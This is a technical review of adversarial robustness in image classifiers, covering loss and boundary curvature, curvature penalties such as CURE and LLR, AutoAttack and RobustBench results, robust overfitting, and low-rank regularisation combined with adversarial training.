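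For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector w. An attacker confined to a subspace can use only the part of w that lies in that subspace. If the subspace is random and has m of the d input dimensions, that part has on average m/d of the squared length of w, so the attacker has to move about √(d/m) times as far as an unrestricted one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, an attack along a random direction has to be about 55 times as long as the best attack. With a random subspace of 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only about 10.

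Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds, up to constants, for curved boundaries that are flat enough. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it. They define the curvature as 1 divided by the smallest of these balls' radii. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the theorem requires this smallest radius to be at least 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary.

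In tests on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces of every size tested, down to 1% of the input dimension. Fawzi and colleagues took this as a sign that the boundaries are nearly flat. Two-dimensional slices of the boundaries also looked almost straight, except where the boundaries of different classes met. The researchers did not compute the curvature directly, which is difficult in so many dimensions.

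The theorem gives the ratio between two distances, but not the size of either. A flat boundary can still pass very close to every input, as in the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues found easy to fool.

### A bound on the smallest harmful change

The curvature of the loss has a more direct connection with worst-case attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the loss near an input x by a quadratic function:

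L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, and let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label. A change of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the gradient and by at most ½να² through the curvature. To change the label, the attacker needs

‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c.

Solving for α gives the lower bound

α ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1).

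There is also an upper bound, because the attacker can always move along u, the direction of greatest curvature. This bound has the same form, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The table uses ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5.

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on the smallest harmful change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Higher curvature brings the boundary closer if the gradient and c stay the same. But the gradient matters at least as much. With no curvature and a gradient of length 10, the lower bound is 0.1, which is smaller than any value in the table.

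The bounds are reliable only if the quadratic approximation holds all the way to the boundary. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and margin 2, the true distance to the boundary is 0.4, but the formula gives 0.47, which is slightly too high for a lower bound. Multiplying the weights by five leaves the true distance at 0.4 but raises the formula's result to about 7. The loss is nearly flat at the input and rises steeply before the boundary, and the second derivative at the input does not capture that rise.

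### How adversarial training changes curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the loss curvature of ResNet-18 before and after a short period of further training on adversarial examples. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and made the examples with DeepFool. They did not build the full Hessian, which has 3,072 rows and columns. Instead they estimated its product with a vector z from two gradients a small distance h apart:

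Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

The original networks' eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, included a few large ones and many near zero. After adversarial training, the large ones were much smaller. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM (%) | DeepFool (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
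| After adversarial training | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

Taking twenty steps instead of one lowered the original network's accuracy by almost 38 points, because the gradient changes along the way. It lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4 points. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points close to the best direction.

Robust classifiers also have flatter decision boundaries. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated boundary curvature from only the labels a classifier returns, by fitting circles to the boundary during an attack. On CIFAR-10, at l2 distances of 1 to 2 from the image, the average logarithm of the curvature was −0.63 for a standard WideResNet and between −1.64 and −3.32 for seven robust ones. On ImageNet, at the smallest distances compared, the average was 3.24 for a standard ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and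 0.80 for three robust ones.

Flatter networks were not always more robust. The flattest CIFAR-10 network had 78.8% robust accuracy under l2 attacks, while a slightly more curved one had 83.7%. Sun also found flatter boundaries in untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, than in targeted attacks, which need a particular one. Yet untargeted attacks usually make faster progress, so low curvature doesn't always mean that an attack is harder, even on a single network. The curvature estimates are also noisy, because the method's estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary was typically off by about 40 degrees.

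Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary from exact derivatives, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and networks with smooth activation functions. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more in these directions than in random ones.

Adversarial training also moved the decision boundary further from the images. Changes of l2 length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions fooled the normally trained network on every image. The adversarially trained network kept 65.4% accuracy in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth, compared with 90.8% on clean images.

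Whether an l2 attack can succeed depends only on the distance from the image to the nearest boundary point, not on the curvature there. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of normally trained networks bend away from the image on average. Flattening such a boundary while keeping its nearest point fixed would bring other parts of it closer to the image. The gain in worst-case robustness comes from the greater distance to the boundary, though the boundary also becomes flatter.

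### CURE: a penalty on loss curvature

Low loss curvature might likewise be a by-product of adversarial training rather than a cause of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z, but estimating it well would take many gradient computations per image.

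CURE uses a single direction instead. Most of the curvature lies in a few directions, and the gradient tends to point towards the most curved one. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in the original CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x.
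2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to length one, which gives z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz.
4. Add a multiple of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the loss.

The penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks with the penalty for 20 epochs. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training under a PGD attack, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. No normally trained network kept more than 0.9% accuracy under this attack.

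| Network and data | CURE, clean (%) | CURE, attacked (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 36.3 | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 41.4 | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 91.1 | 28.4 | 93 | 33 |

CURE reached between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from effects beyond the second derivative or from poorly chosen settings.

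The gains do not seem to come from gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. AutoAttack later reduced the two CIFAR-10 results to 38.5% and 33.7%, according to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Both fell by about 3 points, as did the result for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

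### Penalties on departures from linearity

A second derivative describes the loss very close to the input, but an attacker can use the whole budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measure the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

linearity error = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

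With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 4, a change of 0.5 in the steepest direction raises the loss by 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.5, so the linearity error at that budget is 0.5. In general, an attack can raise the loss by at most the change the gradient predicts plus the linearity error. The LLR penalty takes a few gradient steps to find the perturbation δ with the largest linearity error, then penalises both that error and the predicted change at δ.

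The idea came from adversarial training with weak attacks. When Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 using one or two PGD steps, the linearity error was around 10, and robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more steps, the error was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Training with few steps had produced a jagged loss on which short attacks fail, so high curvature can cause gradient masking. Penalising the linearity error with only two steps gave a smooth loss and 44.5% robust accuracy.

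The table gives results for a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The stronger attack tries each wrong label in turn.

| Training | Clean (%) | Weaker attack (%) | Stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| CURE | 84.5 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 55.0 | 52.8 |

Adversarial training did slightly better than LLR under the weaker attack but 3 points worse under the stronger one. AutoAttack gave almost the same result for LLR, 52.84%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy after 7 hours of training, while adversarial training reached 39.7% after 36 hours. That test used only the weaker attack, on 1,000 images. At 16/255, both methods fell to about 6%.

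Later penalties use the same idea to repair fast adversarial training, which relies on one-step attacks. Networks trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes two remedies. GradAlign aligns the gradient at a clean input with the gradient at a randomly perturbed one. ELLE picks two random points within the perturbation budget and a third on the line between them. It then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the first two. *SORA* (2026) notes that the ELLE penalty takes only three forward passes.

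### Separating curvature from the gradient

These experiments show that curvature penalties work, but they don't isolate curvature, because lowering it usually shrinks the gradient too. For a two-class linear classifier with the logistic loss,

‖g‖² = ν(1 − p) / p,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. At a fixed p, halving the curvature also halves the squared gradient. Qin and colleagues prove a related inequality for networks trained with cross-entropy. It limits the change that the gradient predicts in terms of the linearity error, up to an approximation error. They accordingly found that penalising the linearity error alone could be enough, although adding the gradient term helped on ImageNet.

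Training for robustness can also reduce curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared a penalty on the size of the gradient with adversarial training on ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.6% with the penalty and 56.2% with adversarial training. The average linearity error, measured with ELLE's formula, was 0.0036 after ordinary training, 0.000019 with the penalty and 0.000008 with adversarial training. Penalising only the size of the gradient therefore removed over 99% of the linearity error. The most robust network was also the most nearly linear, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower curvature from that of smaller gradients.

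### Low curvature without robustness

Measured curvature can also be low because the measurement misses the places where the function bends. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero at almost every input, whether or not the network is robust. The scores bend only where the linear pieces meet. Many small flat pieces can form a sharply curved decision boundary, which second derivatives inside the pieces would not detect. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance apart, while Qin and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues used smooth activations.

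The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network does have curvature inside each patch. If J is the Jacobian of the scores and p the list of predicted probabilities, then

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J.

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex within each patch. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that ReLU networks develop locally convex losses during training, which fits the formula.

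When the network is very confident, p is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the rest, so the middle matrix is almost zero. Both the gradient and the curvature are then tiny at correctly classified inputs, even those near the boundary. This happens in the linear classifier with its weights multiplied by five. The rounding classifier from the gradient masking example is an extreme case, with zero curvature almost everywhere. Gradient masking can therefore occur with very low curvature as well as very high curvature, and only a strong attack can show whether a classifier with a flat loss is robust.

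Activation functions have their own curvature, which can affect robustness. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that flatter activation functions largely prevent the loss of robustness that adversarially trained networks often suffer late in training. However, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that both too little and too much curvature reduce robust accuracy. The best results came when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The standard softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, has a maximum of 0.25. The paper explains the upper limit by the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, so it doesn't show that input curvature follows the same pattern.

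### Does low rank lower curvature?

Low rank limits the number of curved directions but not how curved they are. If the first layer has weight matrix W, the loss can be written as G(Wx), where G stands for everything after that multiplication. The chain rule gives

H = Wᵀ H_G W,

where H_G is the Hessian of G. If W has rank r, H has rank at most r, and the loss has no curvature in the directions that W discards. The largest eigenvalue of H depends on the singular values of W and on H_G, and the rank does not cap it.

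Suppose H_G is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of H are then the squares of the singular values of W. For the earlier example matrix, whose largest singular value is 2, the largest eigenvalue is 4. Cutting the matrix to rank 2 leaves this eigenvalue at 4. Subtracting 0.5 from every singular value lowers it to 2.25, but restoring the Frobenius norm afterwards raises it to 4.7.

If 16 perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 are made parallel, the rank falls from 16 to 1, but the largest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 16. If the gradient has size 1 and a harmful change must raise the loss by 1, the lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful change falls from 0.73 to 0.30.

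In a ReLU classifier, the rank of H is already very small. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has rank at most one less than the number of classes, so with ten classes H has at most 9 non-zero eigenvalues out of 3,072 inside any patch. Reducing the first layer to rank 50 doesn't lower that limit. With smooth activations, low rank in a later layer need not limit the rank of H. For example, a score that sums 100 softplus units has an output layer of rank 1, but its Hessian can have rank 100.

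Limiting how much each layer can stretch its input is a more direct way to control curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if every layer has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature of the whole network is at most the sum of its layers' curvature bounds, whatever their rank. In a ReLU network, the corresponding bound on loss curvature grows with the square of each layer's spectral norm. In the VGG16 layer that Schotthöfer and colleagues examined, the spectral norm was 49% higher after low-rank training, which makes that layer's contribution to the bound 2.2 times as large.

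## How well does adversarial training hold up under strong attacks?

Adversarial training has held up under strong attacks far better than most rival defences, but it leaves many images vulnerable. The leading CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of images attacked with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks are usually somewhat less accurate on clean images, take much longer to train, and are less robust to types of attack they were not trained on. Their robustness on test images can also fall while it is still rising on training images. The best remedy so far has been more training data rather than a penalty on the weights.

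### The early record

On CIFAR-10, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, even when PGD took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. When they trained a very small MNIST network on PGD examples, it gave every image the same label, although the same network could learn to classify clean digits accurately. Robust classification therefore seems to need more capacity than ordinary classification, which is a reason for caution about any defence that removes parameters.

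In the tests that Athalye and colleagues ran a year later, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The six completely broken defences fell to between 0% and 9%, and the one partly broken defence kept 55% on the easier MNIST data. The data sets and budgets differed, so these figures do not rank the defences fairly. Some of the broken defences were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, and the figures leave out those versions. The other defence that did not rely on masked gradients, a variant of adversarial training that reuses examples made against an earlier network, kept only 15% at half the budget.

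### How AutoAttack works

Plain PGD needs someone to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed this choice in AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their version of PGD, AutoPGD, adjusts its steps as follows:

1. Start with steps twice as long as the attack budget, to explore the whole permitted region.
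2. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
3. After each halving, restart from the best point found so far.

The usual loss can mislead an attack too. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores 10, 8 and 5, and the first label is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predicted label, but it makes the classifier so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

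−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the score of the true label, z_w is the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. This loss is −0.4 in the example with or without the multiplication and becomes positive once the predicted label is wrong.

The new loss lowered accuracy more than the new step sizes did. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.8% under PGD with a well-chosen fixed step and the cross-entropy loss. AutoPGD lowered it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the new loss.

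AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail:

- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss
- AutoPGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces each of those labels
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times

AutoAttack needs no tuning for each new defence, and it quickly exposed weak evaluations. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying an image. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion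 Models for Robust Classifier Training* that attacks designed for such defences often break them.

### The best results now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with normally trained ones. The table shows the leading network in each category as of July 2026, with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the category's average loss of clean accuracy, counting only networks that Bunzel could compare with a normally trained network of exactly the same architecture.

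| Data and budget | Leading network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Average clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

All four leaders date from 2024 and use MeanSparse, a method applied after adversarial training to suppress small variations in a network's features. The WideResNet-94-16 has roughly 365 million parameters, judging from the sizes of shallower versions. Swin-L, a transformer, has about 200 million.

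Newer networks have come close to these robust accuracies but have not beaten them. The largest transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10, with 95.8% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 0.7 points below the leader's, but its clean accuracy was 7 points higher. The best ImageNet network of Huang and colleagues reached 56.4%. For comparison, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% under AutoAttack.

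### How much more scale could add

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted the formula

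loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and both B and E depend on the quality of the images.

The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of that size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger run with 500 million training samples then reached 73.7%, a record at the time.

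The same fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the record network took a little over 10²¹. This estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and assumes the networks and training methods of 2024, so it is a rough guide at best.

Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid test images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%. Using their answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the team judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Removing them raises the network's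 accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The network is still 17 points behind, although the human estimate comes from a very small sample of three people from one team.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason for the gap. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. A set of images that fills almost the whole input space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even those had far more dimensions than the photographs. This correlation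 doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

### Clean accuracy and training cost

The table's losses of clean accuracy are averages over 9 to 41 networks per category. Bunzel also compared each network with the best normally trained network of any design, which raises the average loss to 12 points on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks and 18 on ImageNet. Those larger losses partly reflect differences in architecture, so the table's figures, which are matched by architecture, are a better measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

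A trainer can partly control this trade-off with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. It combines the loss on clean images with a penalty, weighted by β, on how much an attack changes the network's predictions. Up to a point, raising β usually increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. But when Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6, both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, from 94.4% to 93.1% and from 71.3% to 70.7% respectively.

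Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. Longer training brings modest gains. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 72.2% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000. At the speed they report, the longer run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, if each epoch covers 50,000 images.

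### Attacks that training did not cover

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training. In the results Huang and colleagues list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only against l-infinity attacks has 70.7% robust accuracy under those attacks at 8/255 and 69.8% under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The leading network trained against l2 attacks has the same basic architecture and reaches 87.3% under them, although MeanSparse accounts for some of the difference.

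Progress under one norm may not carry over to another. A modified version of the WideResNet gained 0.4 points under l-infinity attacks but lost 1.1 under l2 attacks. On ImageNet, two networks of different designs scored 54.3% and 54.9% under l-infinity attacks, but 43.5% and 50.8% under l2 attacks with a budget of 2.0. *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore recommends testing under several norms, and applies l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks to ten RobustBench networks.

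Adversarial training can also fail to protect against changes slightly larger than those used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues held up well to l-infinity changes of 0.3, the size it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer often harms test accuracy in adversarial training, though it seldom does in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They call this pattern robust overfitting, and the table shows it on four data sets. All figures are robust accuracies under PGD, in per cent. The l-infinity budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255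 for the rest, and the l2 budgets were about 0.3 and 0.5.

| Data | l-infinity, best | l-infinity, final | l2, best | l2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks avoids the later decline. Many newer methods owed their apparent advantage to this early stopping. TRADES seemed a clear advance with 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but plain PGD training does as well with early stopping. The best figures are slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping point.

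Robust overfitting is a growing gap between adversarial risk on training data and on new data, the gap that the generalisation bounds are meant to limit. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) shows how this gap can grow without hurting clean accuracy. A classifier that labels clean images correctly but is easy to attack can be modified to give each training image's label everywhere within the attack budget around that image, and left unchanged elsewhere. The modified classifier resists every attack on the training images and still labels clean test images correctly, but most test images are as vulnerable as before.

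Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can do this with roughly N × D extra parameters, for N training images of D numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million, which the larger networks can accommodate, although the theorem leaves out constants and logarithms. A classifier that also resists attacks on new images may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D for the worst possible data, but photographs may be much easier.

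The theorem gives mixed support to complexity control. A network with fewer parameters has less capacity to memorise its training images, but also less capacity to represent the more complicated boundary that real robustness may require. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, changing the network's size did not eliminate robust overfitting.

### Which remedies have worked

Rice and colleagues tried l1 and l2 penalties on the weights, masking out patches of the training images, and blending pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping, and adding a penalty to early stopping made little difference. Since an l2 penalty directly limits the Frobenius norms in the bounds, this is fairly strong evidence that controlling weight size is not enough. They did not test a rank penalty. Training on extra unlabelled images was the only method that sometimes beat early stopping, although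 its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Extra training images have since become the main remedy. Most come from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. Huang and colleagues call this arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting. In their comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1 million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million, though the second run was also longer. A slightly deeper network trained without generated images reached 55.3%.

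Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the data more directly by changing the mix of images while keeping the transformer and the length of training the same. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, the transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. With only generated images, its accuracy under attack was 73.6%. The team used the last checkpoint instead of stopping early, which suggests that little robust overfitting remained.

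The bounds also improve with more data. Going from 50,000 images to 50 million would divide the term that allows for higher error on new examples by about 32 if the generated images were as good as new photographs. They are not, so theory and experiment agree that more data helps, but not on how much.

Huang and colleagues also measured the rank of the network's internal representations by counting how many principal components of its features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The count was 14 after ordinary adversarial training and 11 with generated images, which fits the idea that low rank helps. Training the classifier to make its features resemble those inside the diffusion model raised robust accuracy again, but it also raised the count, to 15 with generated images and 42 without them. Since robustness improved both when the count fell and when it rose, lower rank is unlikely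 to be the main cause.

### Why the alternating steps may not converge

The alternating steps of adversarial training can cycle without converging. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove this even for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.1 and 0.1. Refitting the classifier to these examples makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the original averages to 0.5 and −0.5, and refitting makes the weight positive again.

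With enough such inputs and a strong enough penalty on the weights, the classifier never converges. In an experiment on artificial data, the alternating procedure reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. There is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In it, the attacker shifts both averages to zero and the trainer ignores the input. A trainer can find the robust classifier by putting the closed-form worst case into the loss and minimising the result directly.

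The cycle in the example depends on refitting the classifier completely between attacks. Ordinary adversarial training takes one small step and then attacks again. For a linear classifier with an exact attack, this amounts to gradient descent on the closed-form loss, which converges if the steps shrink suitably. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because their loss isn't convex.

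## Do low-rank regularisation and adversarial training work better together?

The evidence that low-rank regularisation and adversarial training work better together comes mainly from one experiment, which cannot separate the effect of lower rank from that of smaller weights. In better-controlled tests, low-rank networks gain from adversarial training but stay less robust than full-rank networks trained the same way. Low rank has been more useful for reducing the resources that adversarial training needs. Fine-tuning a large network on adversarial examples through low-rank updates to its weights takes fewer resources, usually with a small loss of robustness.

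### The four-way experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the two defences on four multi-label data sets, using half of each for training.

| Data | Examples | Labels | Average labels per example | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware (stalking apps) | 966 | 16 | 2.07 | linear SVM |
| Genbase (proteins) | 662 | 27 | 1.25 | linear SVM |
| VOC2012 (photographs) | 17,125 | 20 | 1.39 | Inception-V3 |
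| Planet (satellite images) | 40,479 | 17 | 2.87 | Inception-V3 |

Inception-V3 is a deep convolutional network. Each classifier was trained in four ways: with neither defence, with a nuclear-norm penalty, with adversarial training, and with both. The penalty strength λ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Their measure of attackability is the average number of labels that an attacker can flip within an l2 budget. Finding the largest possible set of labels is NP-hard, and 20 labels have about a million subsets, so they search greedily:

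1. Start with an empty set of target labels and no perturbation.
2. For each label outside the set, divide the size of its score by the length of the score's gradient. This estimates how far the input is from that label's boundary.
3. Add a label with one of the smallest ratios.
4. Run PGD to flip all the labels in the set together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the perturbation reaches the budget, then count the labels in the set.

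A label with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 has an estimated distance of 0.2, while one with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 2 has an estimated distance of 0.5. The search picks the first label, even though its score is higher. A simpler greedy search would run a separate attack for every candidate label, which takes 94 attacks to choose 5 labels out of 20. Using the ratio reduces the number of attacks to 4, and in tests it flipped about as many labels. Both searches can miss larger sets, so the count may understate how attackable a classifier is.

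On all four data sets, the low-rank penalty reduced the number of flipped labels more than adversarial training, which had little effect alone. Stronger penalties reduced the number further, and classifiers trained with both defences had the fewest flipped labels. Results were similar for ResNet-50 on the two image sets and for a different attack on Creepware.

### What the penalty did to clean accuracy

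The penalty also made the classifiers worse on clean data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Micro F1 pools all the labels, while macro F1 averages each label's F1 score, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Data | Micro F1, no penalty | Micro, λ = 0.01 | Micro, λ = 0.1 | Macro F1, no penalty | Macro, λ = 0.01 | Macro, λ = 0.1 |
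|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.760 | 0.600 | 0.471 | 0.662 | 0.343 | 0.110 |
| Genbase | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.634 | 0.733 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
| VOC2012 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.602 | 0.736 | 0.709 | 0.143 |
| Planet | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.361 | 0.347 | 0.192 |

At the strongest penalty, the network had largely stopped recognising most of the 20 VOC2012 labels, and their F1 scores add up to only 2.9, compared with 14.7 without the penalty. A low count of flipped labels can therefore reflect a less useful classifier. No attack can flip the labels of a classifier that answers "no" for every label on every input, and on VOC2012 such a classifier would get only 1.39 labels wrong per photograph. At λ = 0.01 the deep networks lost little clean accuracy, so any gain in robustness there would be better evidence.

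### Rank or smaller weights?

A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks the weights as well as lowering their rank, and Yang and colleagues did not hold the weight size fixed.

Smaller weights could explain both the drop in flipped labels and the drop in F1, even without a change in rank. Suppose a label's score is w·x − 0.5, where w has length 2 and a positive score means "yes". An input with w·x = 0 gets a "no" and lies 0.25 from the boundary. If the penalty halves w but leaves the constant unchanged, this distance doubles to 0.5, and an input that originally had w·x = 0.8 changes from a "yes" to a "no". On Creepware, about 14 of the 16 correct answers for each app are "no", so most answers would become harder to flip while the classifier missed more of the true labels.

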